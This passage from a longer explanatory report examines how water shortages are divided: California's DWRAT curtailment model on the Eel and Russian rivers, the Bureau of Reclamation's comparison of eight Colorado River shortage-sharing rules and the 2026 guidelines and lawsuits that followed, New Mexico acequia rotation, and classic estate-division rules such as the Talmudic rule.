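Many post-1914 users near the mouth of the Eel kept their full supply in the model, while some riparian users in the dry headwaters lost theirs. About three-quarters of the cuts were in sub-basins whose flow the model estimated from a single gauge below Lake Pillsbury, where the estimated natural flow that day was zero. An error in that estimate could have affected about 95 users.

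The same headwaters supply the Potter Valley Project, which diverts water to the Russian River. Its owner, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, held a 1905 right that made up 82 percent of the basin's demand that day. Lord reconstructed June 30 flows back to 1911 and estimated that the 1905 right would have been short of water in 64 percent of years, while a 2001 right near the river's mouth would never have been short.

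Lord and colleagues suggest giving each user a threshold. When the reading on a nearby gauge falls below it, that user must stop taking water. People could then plan ahead and check the reading themselves. In Lord's calculations, the threshold was 814 acre-feet a day at the Scotia gauge for the 1905 right and 24 for the 2001 right.

The comparison cannot show whether the model's list was better than the board's, because both depended on estimates of flow and use. DWRAT left out reservoir releases and return flows, so it probably curtailed too many users. With recent demand and the reconstructed flows, it curtailed at least one user on June 30 in 88 of 102 years, whereas before 2014 the state had curtailed rights only in 1977. But the board's later actions give the model some support. According to Laird, by early August the board had recalibrated two gauges and lifted curtailments for 22 appropriators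 on the lower river, where DWRAT had found water.

The Eel run also treated all the water as available to users and reserved none for fish. The formulas include a term for environmental flow, but Lund and colleagues report that local flow requirements were largely unavailable in all four basins they modelled, so the term was zero on the Eel.

On the Sacramento in 2015, DWRAT's results were closer to the board's in months when the board was curtailing rights. Tweet found that in those months DWRAT cut a smaller share of appropriators than the board did, by an average of 6 percentage points. From November to April, the board cut no appropriators, while DWRAT cut between 3 and 76 percent of them.

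### Official use on the Russian River

Laird wrote in 2018 that the board did not yet use DWRAT to issue notices. That changed in the next drought, on the Russian River north of San Francisco, whose watershed is home to 360,000 people. The board sent its first orders there in August 2021. The State Water Board's *Russian River Drought Response* confirms that the board used DWRAT to allocate the available supply when determining who had to stop taking water. Between June 2022 and March 2023, the board published 15 lists showing the status of each right, and users had to check whether theirs was listed. The board rescinded the orders on March 29, 2023.

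The State Water Board's version differs from the original in several ways. It divides the watershed into 28 sub-basins, runs the upper and lower river separately and counts imported water, according to the board's *Supply and Demand Assessment (SDA)*. Staff also wrote scripts to find duplicate reports, unit-conversion errors and diversions mapped in the wrong place. According to *Water Supply and Demand Assessment Program* (Dutton, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2024), the tool allocated water monthly using supply forecasts, demand figures and priority dates. The board has published the code, so a user who loses water can look for the reason. Its pages on the tool do not report how often the lists were wrong.

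The program could not answer some questions, such as who could claim water from Lake Mendocino, a reservoir on the upper river with a reserve of up to 10,000 acre-feet for junior users in Sonoma County. The State Water Board's *Finding of Emergency* (2022) acknowledges that the board had no complete list of these claimants. For 2021, the board had decided that none of the reserve was available because the water was needed to maintain the river's minimum flow. For 2022, it set target lake levels below which junior users would again get nothing from the reserve. A program can apply these targets once officials have chosen them, but it cannot identify the claimants missing from the board's list.

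The emergency rule has lapsed, but the State Water Board is extending the approach. Dutton and colleagues describe three pilot watersheds, plans for six more and a $15 million modelling contract. The board has also used DWRAT's structure in a tool that estimates how much Russian River water is left for new rights.

The board also worked with local users on a voluntary sharing program for the upper river as an alternative to curtailment. Sam Boland-Brien, a supervising engineer at the board, told the North Bay Business Journal (*Restrictions expected as early as June for Russian River water users*) that the priority system is normally "all or nothing", but that a sharing agreement with enough members could get everybody through the drought.

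## One shortage divided under eight rules

The State Water Board's program divided the Russian River's water using a ranking already fixed by law, but on the Colorado River the rule itself was in dispute. In January 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the Colorado's largest dams, published a comparison of the same shortages divided under eight rules.

The 1922 Colorado River Compact was based on an average flow of about 18 million acre-feet (maf) a year. The Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* puts the average for 2000–2024 at 12.9 maf. Arizona, California and Nevada, which draw from Lake Mead and the river below it, together have rights to 7.5 maf a year, and Mexico has rights to another 1.5 maf. The agreements on who takes less when Lake Mead is low expire in 2026, and the states could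 not agree on a replacement.

The comparison is in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Shortage Allocation Model and Alternative Distribution Model Documentation* (2026), an appendix to its draft plan for the river. Interested groups had asked for a wide range of models. A list of correspondence from the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona includes a July 2024 letter in which tribes in the basin asked the Bureau to model another way of distributing shortages.

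### The eight rules

Three of the rules rank users within each state and differ in how they split the loss among the states:

- Priority follows the Bureau's reading of existing law.
- Current strategies uses the split in the expiring agreements of 2007 and 2019.
- Priority with the states' split uses one that Arizona, California and Nevada proposed in March 2024.

The other five would require changes to laws, contracts or agreements:

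- Pro rata cuts every entitlement by about the same percentage.
- Pro rata with the states' split applies the 2024 proposal first and then shares each state's loss proportionally.
- Priority sparing tribes exempts all tribal water from the cuts and ranks everyone else.
- Pro rata sparing tribes exempts the same water and shares the loss among everyone else.
- Pro rata sparing the oldest tribal rights exempts only tribal rights that date from before June 25, 1929.

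Rights from before that date, called present perfected rights, total about 3.4 maf. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Water Deliveries* (2026) explains that they rank above all others on the lower river.

### Full use and no trade

Each model is an Excel workbook that takes a total shortage, whatever its cause, and calculates what each right-holder loses. The Bureau assumed that every holder uses its full entitlement every year. It left out the credits users earn by storing conserved water in Lake Mead. It also left out trade, so water that California farm districts transfer to cities still counts as the districts' own. All amounts are for water consumed, which excludes water that flows back to the river.

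The Bureau classed each right under tribes, domestic users or irrigators according to its main purpose, even though some irrigation districts also supply towns. The domestic group is mostly cities.

The Bureau warns that the models are for comparing options and are not "implementation tools". They are less precise than its yearly review of water orders, and some of the rules may be impossible to adopt. Even under the same rule, results depend on modelling choices. When a shortage of 1.5 maf is divided by priority, Nevada loses 88,982 acre-feet in the workbook and 82,820 in the Bureau's main model of the river.

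### Losses at 1.5 million acre-feet

The next table shows what each group would lose in a shortage of 1.5 maf, in kaf and as a percentage of its entitlements. The 1.5 maf includes an assumed 250 kaf for Mexico, so the three states together would lose 1,250 kaf.

| Rule | Tribes (entitled to 1,104) | Domestic users (1,606) | Irrigators (4,750) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 489 (44%) | 752 (47%) | 34 (0.7%) |
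| Priority, states' split | 346 (31%) | 858 (53%) | 70 (1.5%) |
| Priority sparing tribes | 0 | 1,157 (72%) | 80 (1.7%) |
| Pro rata | 189 (17%) | 273 (17%) | 789 (17%) |
| Pro rata, states' split | 291 (26%) | 346 (22%) | 613 (13%) |
| Pro rata sparing oldest tribal rights | 113 (10%) | 292 (18%) | 846 (18%) |
| Pro rata sparing tribes | 0 | 321 (20%) | 929 (20%) |

(Current strategies is missing because it imposes fixed cuts, which at this depth add up to only 914 kaf. The other rows come within about 25 kaf of 1,250.)

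The choice of units affects how harsh each rule looks. In acre-feet, pro rata sharing seems harsh on irrigators, who lose 23 times as much as they do under priority. In percentages, pro rata sharing treats all three groups alike, and priority looks harsh on tribes and cities. Showing only one column would favor one side of the argument.

Exempting the tribes also increases other users' losses by very different amounts, depending on the rule. Under pro rata, everyone else's loss rises from about 17 percent to 20 percent. Under priority, cities take most of the added loss, and theirs rises from 47 percent to 72 percent.

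The U.S. Supreme Court considered pro rata sharing among the three states in *Arizona v. California* (1963). In a passage that the Bureau of Reclamation quotes, the justices wrote that such sharing "seems equitable on its face" but that closer study might show the opposite. They left the choice of method largely to the Secretary of the Interior, who had to respect present perfected rights. Congress narrowed that choice in 1968.

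### Why California loses nothing

| Place | Loss under priority (acre-feet) | Loss under pro rata (acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 1,161,018 | 469,290 |
| California | 0 | 731,471 |
| Nevada | 88,982 | 49,873 |
| Mexico (assumed) | 250,000 | 249,365 |

The priority figures take only a few steps to calculate. Mexico has a right to 1.5 of the 9 maf, so the Bureau assumed that it would bear a sixth of the shortage. Any real cut to Mexico would depend on a treaty and on separate talks. The Bureau then set aside the present perfected rights, which keep their water at this depth, and calculated Nevada's share of the states' loss from the rest:

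(300,000 − 8,698) ÷ (7,500,000 − 3,407,835) = 7.12 percent

Nevada's share is its allotment minus its present perfected rights, divided by the same figure for all three states combined. Arizona bears the other 92.88 percent, which includes the share that would otherwise fall on California. This is because a 1968 law limits diversions by the Central Arizona Project, a canal system that carries river water to the middle of the state, during a shortage so that California can keep its 4.4 maf. In the model, California loses nothing until the project and other Arizona rights of the same rank are cut to zero, at a total shortage of about 1.81 maf.

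Under the states' own split, California takes part of the loss earlier. The state's lowest-ranked user is the Metropolitan Water District, which supplies southern California cities. The split therefore reduces the tribes' loss in the first table but raises the cities' loss, even though the ranking within each state stays the same.

### Old claims and low-ranked water

Tribes lose 44 percent under the priority rule, even though reserved rights rank from the date a reservation was created. The Bureau's lists show that the tribal total combines water of very different rank.

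Five reservations along the river hold present perfected rights to about 503 kaf, some dating from 1865, and lose none of it at 1.5 maf. But about 550 kaf has Arizona's lowest major priority, and most of it comes through the Central Arizona Project. The remaining 50 kaf belongs to the Ak-Chin Indian Community and ranks between the two.

At 1.5 maf, the Bureau's formulas leave the project with about 219 of its 1,295 kaf, so tribes that depend on it lose heavily. Some of these tribes received project water when they settled their water claims. A settlement can therefore give a tribe a definite quantity of water but a much lower priority than the reservation's age would suggest.

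The federal government must back up part of this settlement water during shortages, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026). The same document proposes a pool of about 450,000 acre-feet in Lake Mead, which could help meet that duty and offset some other tribal losses.

### Deeper shortages

In a shortage of 1.5 million acre-feet, the tribes lose more than twice as much water under the priority rule as under the pro rata rule. The gap closes as the shortage deepens. Losses in the next table are in thousands of acre-feet (kaf).

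| Total shortage | Tribes: priority | Tribes: pro rata | Domestic: priority | Domestic: pro rata | Irrigators: priority | Irrigators: pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 maf | 241 | 76 | 277 | 109 | 6 | 316 |
| 1.5 maf | 489 | 189 | 752 | 273 | 34 | 789 |
| 3.0 maf | 567 | 378 | 1,425 | 546 | 467 | 1,578 |
| 4.0 maf | 585 | 503 | 1,518 | 728 | 1,191 | 2,104 |
| 5.0 maf | 601 | 629 | 1,602 | 910 | 1,924 | 2,630 |

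Under priority, the tribes' loss grows quickly as the shortage deepens until the Central Arizona Project runs dry, then almost stops growing because most of their remaining water is held under very senior rights. Under pro rata, their loss grows at a constant rate, and by the time the shortage reaches 5 maf it is slightly larger than under priority, at 629 kaf compared with 601 kaf.

A shortage that deep is well beyond what the government is planning for. The Bureau's preferred plan covers cuts of up to 3 maf to the three states, or 3.6 maf with Mexico's assumed share, and the Bureau included the deeper figures only for information. Within the planned range, pro rata takes less water from the tribes in total at every depth the Bureau compared.

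However, the effects differ widely among the tribes included in the total. At 5 maf, priority leaves the 503 kaf of present perfected rights untouched and takes all of the other 601 kaf. Pro rata takes a little over half of each. Switching from priority to pro rata would therefore take about 280 kaf from the five river reservations and return about 250 kaf to tribes with lower-ranked water. Even at 1.5 maf, the Colorado River Indian Reservation would lose about 63 kaf under pro rata and nothing under priority. The table groups these tribes in one column, but they could reasonably disagree about which rule is better.

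The size of the shortage also changes who gives up water to protect the tribes. In a 1.5 maf shortage, adding the tribal exemption to the priority rule cuts cities' supply by another 405 kaf and irrigators' by 46 kaf. In a 5 maf shortage, it cuts irrigators' supply by another 630 kaf and cities' by nothing, because cities would already have lost 99.7 percent of their entitlements under priority alone. The rule has no protected minimum for households like the one California uses on the Scott and Shasta.

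The Bureau's 2007 model divided losses in proportion to the states' full allotments. This caused no trouble then because nobody was considering cuts large enough to reach the present perfected rights, which are the oldest. At around 5 million acre-feet, the same method could have cut some of those rights in one state while lower-ranked users in another still received water. The Bureau fixed this by subtracting the present perfected rights before calculating the states' shares.

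A designer can test an allocation rule in the same way before adopting it, by running it at several depths of shortage and reporting each group's losses. Under priority, irrigators lose 0.7 percent at 1.5 maf but 41 percent at 5 maf, so a test at 1.5 maf alone would suggest that the rule barely affects them. The groups should also be small enough to show when a rule affects their members differently, which the tribal total does not show. An AI allocator can easily produce such a table, but someone still has to choose the groups and decide which losses are acceptable.

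### Harm that acre-feet do not measure

The models count every lost acre-foot equally, although a city might replace one by pumping groundwater while a farmer might have to leave a field unplanted. A tribe might lose water that it has a right to but has not yet built the canals to use. The Bureau of Reclamation counts that loss because losing a future use is also a harm, but the table does not separate it from losses of water that people already depend on. According to the Bureau, the models' results feed into separate analyses of economic effects, land use and tribal assets.

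Because the models assume full use, the losses they calculate can also be larger than the cuts people would notice. Schmidt, Castle and colleagues (2026), in *The Colorado River Water Supply Crisis in a Few Graphs*, found that the three states' use in 2023–2025, and their forecast use for 2026, was 1.4 to 1.7 maf a year below 7.5 maf. Both actual and forecast use are therefore below the 6.25 maf the models would leave the states in a 1.5 maf shortage. Some individual users would still face new cuts, since the models distribute the water differently.

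The Central Arizona Project's *Economic Impacts to Central Arizona of Reductions in CAP Deliveries* measures losses from a baseline of 900 kaf in deliveries, while the Bureau's formulas start from 1,295 kaf. The paper estimates that deliveries would fall to 237 kaf under one of the Bureau's draft plans, which imposes cuts of up to 1.48 maf by priority. The Bureau's formulas give almost the same remaining supply, about 233 kaf. The project's estimate of the loss is therefore 663 kaf, smaller than the Bureau's 1,062 kaf, even though the project has an interest in showing large losses.

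Some of the harm falls on people and places with no entitlement to water. Farm runoff feeds the Salton Sea, a large lake in southern California. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Affected Environment and Environmental Consequences* (2026) calculates that pro rata sharing of a shortage of 3 million acre-feet could cut the Imperial and Coachella Valley districts' water by about 926,000 acre-feet and reduce the flow into the lake to about 783,000 acre-feet a year. The Bureau did not study the effects on the lake, partly because a long-range plan for the lake had already considered flows that low.

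### What changed in July

The notice for the final plan, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), appeared on July 31, 2026. The plan again includes an appendix on the models, and the state shares under priority are the same as in January. Arizona bears 77.4 percent of the first 1.81 maf of shortage, Nevada 5.93 percent, Mexico an assumed 16.67 percent and California nothing. The losses by group given here are the January figures.

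Under the Bureau of Reclamation's plan, existing law decides who loses water unless the right-holders agree otherwise. For 2027 and 2028, the Bureau modelled the first 1.5 million acre-feet of cuts using a split that Arizona, California and Nevada proposed in May. Under that split, California would lose 440,000 acre-feet that the priority rule would let it keep, and Arizona's loss would fall from 1,161,000 acre-feet to 760,000.

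## Negotiated shortage-sharing on the Colorado River

Holders of senior water rights bargain when they doubt that seniority alone will bring them water. Under the split that Arizona, California and Nevada proposed in May 2026, California would give up water that its seniority would otherwise protect. Idaho's senior canal companies also settled with junior pumpers in 2024.

### Why a senior state would bargain

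California's share of the Colorado River passes through two dams. Glen Canyon Dam holds back Lake Powell and releases water through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, where Hoover Dam releases it to Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico. If Lake Powell drops below 3,490 feet above sea level, water can leave only through a set of outlets that may not withstand continuous use. If Lake Mead drops below 950 feet, Hoover Dam too can release much less water. According to the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026), the two lakes together held 12.5 million acre-feet in August 2026, the least since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963. The preceding winter's snowpack had been the lowest since records began in the 1930s. A senior right is worth little if the dam can't release the water, so California can gain from a fuller lake even when some of the extra water comes out of its own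 share.

The states also wanted to stay out of court. The 1922 Colorado River Compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) and the same to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming). It forbids the upper states from depleting the flow to the Lower Basin below 75 maf in any ten-year period. The two basins disagree about whether a shortfall caused by drought would break this rule. A lawsuit over the question could take years. Arizona sued California over the river in 1952 and did not get a ruling until 1963.

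If the states fail to agree, the secretary of the interior decides. Earlier agreements had mostly made this unnecessary. In 2007 the Interior Department adopted guidelines that tied cuts in the lower states to the level of Lake Mead, because the older federal criteria had no definite rules for low reservoirs. In 2019 all seven states backed drought plans with further voluntary reductions. AgNews 890 described the plans at the time as a way to avoid lake levels that would trigger dramatic cuts. These agreements kept the states out of court, but the lakes kept falling, and the department concluded that the measures had been too weak.

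### Who takes the cuts

On August 21, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed a ten-year framework and its first set of rules, the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). The rules reduce the three lower states' supply from 7.5 to 6.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028 and divide the cut according to the May split.

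| State | Cut per year (acre-feet) | Share of its allotment | Compared with the priority model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | 27% | 401,000 less |
| California | 440,000 | 10% | 440,000 more |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 17% | 39,000 less |

Nevada loses almost exactly what it would lose under pro rata sharing. California would lose nothing under priority, but its cut is about 60 percent of the 731,000 acre-feet it would lose under pro rata sharing. The result is a compromise between the two rules, whether or not the negotiators calculated it this way.

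Mexico negotiated separately. WaterWorld's *U.S., Mexico agree to Colorado River operating measures through 2028* reports that the two countries signed an agreement on September 2 to cut Mexico's deliveries by 250,000 acre-feet in each of the two years. That brings the total to 1.5 maf a year.

Reuters put the lower states' reduction at about 21 percent, which appears to include the extra conservation they promised, since 1.25 maf alone is 17 percent of 7.5 maf. Either percentage is larger than the cut people will have to make from recent use. Schmidt and colleagues found that the three states already used less than 6.25 maf a year in 2023–2025, although federal programs paid for some of that saving.

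### What California gets in return

Much of California's gain comes from credits for stored water. A city that recycles its wastewater, or a farm district that leaves fields unplanted, can store the saved water in Lake Mead and take it out in a later year. The government calls these credits intentionally created surplus. The credits require forbearance agreements, in which other users promise not to claim the saved water. Credits also give users less reason to take their full amount every year to avoid losing it.

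The credits shrink over time. If a city saves 100,000 acre-feet in 2027, the government immediately adds 10,000 to the common supply, then deducts 3 percent of the balance each year for evaporation. The city has about 87,300 acre-feet at the end of 2028 and 66,400 at the end of 2037. It also cannot withdraw anything in a year that begins with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, so it could be unable to use the water in the kind of drought it was saving for.

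*Lower Division States' Proposal for 2026–2028 Colorado River Operations* (Entsminger, 2026) set out the terms the three states wanted. California would be able to store another 300,000 acre-feet of credits, and the Imperial Irrigation District, its large farm district near the Mexican border, would earn them on the same terms as other users. The deadline for withdrawing credits would move from 2036 to 2038.

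California could also use credits to cover up to 600,000 of the 880,000 acre-feet it gives up over the two years. It would keep taking that water and reduce its credit balance instead, so it might have to cut its use by only 280,000 acre-feet. Covering a cut with credits does not raise Lake Mead that year, though it does reduce what users can withdraw later. The final guidelines limit the three states' combined withdrawals to 800,000 acre-feet from 2026 through 2028, so if California used its full 600,000, the other two would have at most 200,000 left.

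The rest of California's gain is harder to put a number on. The states asked for federal money for conservation and for dealing with any effects on the Salton Sea. They kept their legal claims against the Upper Basin. JB Hamby, California's chief negotiator, welcomed "badly needed near-term certainty," according to PBS's *Federal officials announce water cuts as Colorado River supplies continue to plunge*. California's water users may not all see the deal the same way. KXO Radio's *New water agreement* reports that the Imperial district supported the plan but said it was not bound by it.

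### If the states do not sign

The split takes effect only if the three states complete an agreement to carry it out, which they were still working on when Burgum signed the guidelines. According to the Colorado River Board of California's *Lower Basin States Advance Plan to Deliver More Than 3.2 Million Acre-Feet* (2026), Arizona's legislature and the boards of water agencies in California and Nevada also had to approve the plan. The guidelines cover what happens with or without an agreement.

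| | With a lower-state agreement | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Total cut | 1.25 maf a year | 1.25 maf a year |
| Division among states | 760,000, 440,000 and 50,000 | The secretary decides under "applicable law" |
| Extra conservation | At least 700,000 acre-feet by the end of 2028 | Whatever the secretary can arrange with individual users |
| New credits | Users can earn them through 2028 | None after 2026 |
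| Existing credits | Users can withdraw them through 2038 | The 2007 and 2019 rules apply |

The extra conservation is voluntary and depends on funding. California and Arizona each expected to contribute 300,000 acre-feet and Nevada 100,000. This water stays in the lake for everyone, and the users who saved it cannot take it back as they could with credits.

The default rule in the second row is less definite than it looks. Under the framework, the secretary would divide the shortage according to the Law of the River, the treaties, statutes, contracts and court decrees that govern the Colorado. The Department of the Interior acknowledges in its definitions that there is no universally agreed version of this law. It also declined to commit to the priority model that the Bureau of Reclamation had used to predict the result. The states maintained in May that the department had no authority to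 impose the cuts they were proposing without their consent.

A default affects a bargain even if nobody applies it, because each side compares an offer with what it would get without a deal. Suppose California expected the secretary to make cuts either by priority, in which case it would lose nothing, or pro rata, in which case it would lose 731,000 acre-feet a year. If it cared only about the volume of water, it would accept a certain loss of 440,000 acre-feet only if it thought the chance of pro rata cuts was above 60 percent. Since the 1968 law protects California's priority, its negotiators probably thought the chance was much lower. If so, they must have placed considerable value on the credits, the money, avoiding a lawsuit and having a safer reservoir.

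If pro rata had been the settled default, the same states, with the same snowpack, reservoirs and farms, would have reached a different agreement. Arizona would have lost only 469,000 acre-feet without a deal, so it would have had no reason to accept a cut of 760,000, and California would have been the state seeking relief. Whoever writes the default for an AI allocator therefore decides much of the outcome of later negotiations, including those the system only records.

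### People outside the agreement

Three state officials signed the May proposal. The department consulted the basin's 30 federally recognized tribes and held monthly information calls, but the tribes are not parties to the split among the states. The guidelines leave each state to divide its cut among its own users. In Arizona, that puts the Central Arizona Project and the tribes that depend on it at risk first.

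To soften these losses, the guidelines set up the pool in Lake Mead that the Bureau had proposed. The secretary must first use it to meet federal duties under tribal water settlements. Anything left can replace up to 25 percent of the water that each Arizona tribe loses. Under the states' proposal, the states would contribute nothing to the pool, while Arizona tribes would help pay for their own compensation by supplying some of the pool's water at discounted prices.

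Tribes with senior water rights, by contrast, do better when cuts follow priority. Amelia Flores, who chairs the Colorado River Indian Tribes, welcomed the federal plan's protection of priority rights instead of across-the-board cuts, Wallace reported in WLJ, a livestock newspaper. She also asked for better consultation.

Under the framework, credits and forbearance agreements must not infringe the rights of others who hold contracts for river water. Like the no-injury rule, this requirement protects only those who already have a right. Farmworkers who lose jobs when fields go unplanted and people who live beside the Salton Sea have no such contracts. Federal biologists found that the framework was likely to harm two native fish, the razorback sucker and the humpback chub, though not enough to threaten their survival as species.

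### When the parties must talk again

The guidelines contain no formula for a worse drought. The secretary must consult the states, the tribes and others about what to do if forecasts show Lake Mead falling below 1,010 feet within a year, or if they show Lake Powell below 3,500 feet. Any of the seven states can also ask for talks if it thinks releases from reservoirs above Lake Powell are out of proportion to the water held back from the Lower Basin. If Lake Mead looks likely to recover to 1,125 feet, the secretary will discuss giving the lower states more water.

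These triggers ensure that the talks start before the dams are in danger, but they do not determine who would lose water. This keeps every option open, but a city or farm district can't work out its worst case from the guidelines alone.

The two-year rules expire after 2028. By October 2027 the department must start preparing the next set, which could include cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to the lower states. Any division that departs from existing law will again need the consent of the water rights holders.

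The Department of the Interior also ruled out treating the guidelines as a precedent. Under the framework, a state, tribe or user that cooperates or fails to object gives up no legal claim. The states had reserved their rights in similar terms in May. Without such a clause, California would have had good reason to offer less than 440,000 acre-feet, because the next negotiation could have started from that figure, or a judge could have read the offer as an admission about what it owed.

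### Why seven states could not agree

Burgum brought the seven governors together several times without getting a deal. The lower states argue that everyone who uses the river has to use less. In the May proposal, they said they had contributed more than 11 million acre-feet to the system since 2003, and blamed the impasse on the upper states' refusal to commit to reductions. They also argue that the Compact requires the upper states to let enough water through, no matter how dry the year is.

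The upper states reply that a poor snowpack already leaves their users short without any government order, according to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years*. They want the department to run the two big reservoirs according to what the river supplies, instead of releasing water to match demand downstream. They also called for mediation, which the lower states said they were open to.

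The lower states measure their cuts from their full entitlement, while the upper states point to water that never arrived. A Colorado rancher whose creek dries up in July has lost water, but no one's accounts record the loss as a contribution. An allocator that had to share cuts fairly between the basins would first need a common baseline, and choosing one would settle much of the dispute.

The department imposed no mandatory cuts on the upper states, which may voluntarily contribute up to 200,000 acre-feet a year. The lower states had presented their offer as a single package, with cuts that depended on releases from Lake Powell. They had asked for releases of 7 or 8 million acre-feet (maf) a year, depending on the lake's level, and for consultation before any reduction. The department accepted the cuts they offered but can reduce the release to 6 maf under the ordinary rules, or to 5 maf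 after consultation.

### Nevada and Arizona go to court

Nevada sued on August 24, three days after Burgum signed. It asked a federal judge to block the framework, arguing that a flawed review could put the shortages on the three lower states, according to Law360's *Nevada Challenges Feds' Plan For Colorado River Shortages*. *Nevada sues over Colorado River plans, aiming to protect Las Vegas* (Corona, 2026) reports the state's claim that Las Vegas could lose two-thirds of its supply.

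The danger Nevada describes lies in the default after 2028, not in the 50,000 acre-feet it gives up in 2027 and 2028. *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026) gives the possible loss as 213,556 acre-feet out of 300,000. The Bureau's priority formula produces that figure by assigning Nevada 7.12 percent of a 3 million acre-foot cut, the largest that the framework allows. The Interior Department maintains that it has not yet chosen how to divide cuts of that size. Both positions can be sincere, because Nevada has to plan for what the government could do, and the government has promised only to talk first.

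*Utah House speaker criticizes Nevada's Colorado River lawsuit* (Larsen, 2026) reports that the speaker criticized the suit for making a "difficult situation more difficult."

On October 16, Arizona asked to become a party to Nevada's case by filing a motion to intervene. Tom Buschatzke, director of the state's water department, said that Arizona had left more than 5.5 maf in Lake Mead since 2014 and that no state had sacrificed more (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona joins Nevada to fight federal Colorado River plan*). *Arizona joins Nevada's lawsuit vs. US over Colorado River cuts* (Davis, 2026) reports that Arizona fears the decision could eventually dry up the Central Arizona Project. In the Bureau's priority model, the project loses all its water well before cuts reach the framework's maximum.

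Two months earlier, Buschatzke had praised the two-year reductions for the stability they would bring. Arizona can consistently support the temporary split while suing over the framework, and the clause on legal claims allows it to do both. If the suit succeeds, Arizona and Nevada will have a stronger position in the next round of talks. On November 6, Arizona's water department confirmed that the federal government had asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

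### Taking turns on a New Mexico ditch

Sharing is much easier when the users know one another. Spanish settlers brought the acequia, a community irrigation ditch, to New Mexico. The farmers along an acequia elect a ditch boss, the mayordomo, and clean the channel together each spring. They can irrigate more or less as they like when the stream is high, but the mayordomo gives each farm a turn when it is low. Neighboring acequias on the same stream often take turns too, by local custom, even if one is older. This is consistent with Leonard and Libecap's finding that formal rights mattered less in old Hispanic communities.

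Taking turns can also save water. Suppose a ditch carries 4 cfs to four farms, and each farm's side channel loses 0.5 cfs to seepage whenever it is running. If the farms divide the flow continuously, each channel carries 1 cfs and delivers 0.5 cfs, so 2 cfs reaches the fields in total. If one farm at a time takes the whole flow, 3.5 cfs reaches the fields, and each farm averages 0.875 cfs. Under strict date order, the farm with the oldest right would receive all 3.5 cfs for as long as it claimed the full flow.

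An allocator instructed to treat the farms equally at every moment would reject the rotation, because three of the four are always without water. To accept it, the allocator would have to measure equality over a full cycle of turns. The cycle also has to be short enough for the crops to survive between turns, a limit the farmers know but that would have to be specified in the program.

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, too many to meet every spring and agree on turns as the users of an acequia do, so they depend on negotiators, gauges and written agreements. But an acequia also leaves some people out, because only those who already have land on the ditch set the turns.

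### Keeping an agreement separate from the ranking

Software that allocated Lake Mead's water would need to store the priority ranking and the states' agreement as separate records. If a programmer changed California's entitlement from 4.4 to 3.96 million acre-feet, nothing would restore it in 2029. The agreement's record should list who consented, how much each party gives up and when it ends. The allocator could then apply the agreement, check that nobody outside it loses water they have a right to, and return to the ranking when it expires. Developers should also label the 2027 and 2028 deliveries as temporary before training a system on them.

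An expiry date gives users a chance to correct a bad bargain, and it probably makes senior users more willing to accept a deal. It also makes long-term planning harder. A grower who plants an orchard in 2027 will know how the states will divide the river for only the next two years, but the trees will need water for much longer. The framework lets the department adopt longer terms if the states reach a consensus.

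## Writing an allocation objective: priorities, weights and minimums

Before software can apply a ranking or an agreement, someone has to write the rule that turns claims into amounts. Economists call this the bankruptcy problem, in which several people have valid claims on an estate too small to pay them all. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980) gave the problem its modern form. Rules for dividing an estate can also divide a river, provided its users consume all the water they take.

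### Five rules for one shortage

Suppose a river carries 200 units of water. A farm with the oldest right claims 100, a factory with a newer right claims 200, and a town with the newest right claims 300. In the formulas, E is the supply, C is the sum of the claims, cᵢ is one user's claim and xᵢ is the amount that user receives. The numbers a and b take whatever value makes the amounts add up to E.

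| Rule | Formula | In words | Farm, factory, town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | xᵢ = E × cᵢ / C | Everyone receives the same fraction of the claim. | 33, 67, 100 |
| Equal awards | xᵢ = min(cᵢ, a) | Everyone receives the same amount, up to the size of the claim. | 67, 67, 67 |
| Equal losses | xᵢ = max(0, cᵢ − b) | Everyone gives up the same amount, down to zero. | 0, 50, 150 |
| Talmudic | xᵢ = min(cᵢ/2, a) if E ≤ C/2; otherwise max(cᵢ/2, cᵢ − b) | Equal awards apply until everyone has half the claim, and equal losses after that. | 50, 75, 75 |
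| Strict priority | xᵢ = min(cᵢ, what higher ranks leave) | Each user receives the full claim before the next receives anything. | 100, 100, 0 |

The equal-losses rule is hardest on the farm. The three users are 400 units short in total, and an equal cut of about 133 units each would exceed the farm's whole claim. The farm therefore gets nothing, and the other two users lose 150 units each.

Four of the rules need only the supply and the claims. Strict priority also needs a ranking from another source. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) classes strict priority as asymmetric, because two users with identical claims can receive different amounts. In this example, the user with the oldest right also happens to have the smallest claim.

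*How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (Schecter, 2012) retells the puzzle behind the Talmudic rule. The Talmud, a compendium of Jewish law, considers three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is 100, each receives a third of it. If it is 300, they receive 50, 100 and 150, which looks proportional. If it is 200, they receive 50, 75 and 75, which matches neither pattern. An eleventh-century scholar wrote that his predecessors could make no sense of the passage.

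In the 1980s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the answer in another Talmudic case. Two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment, so they split only the other half and end up with three-quarters and one-quarter. The same reasoning works for any two users of the river. The farm and the town receive 125 units between them. The farm claims only 100, so it concedes 25 to the town. Both claim the remaining 100, so they split it, which gives the farm 50 and the town 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any set of claims, exactly one division splits every pair's combined share this way.

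### What each division costs in total value

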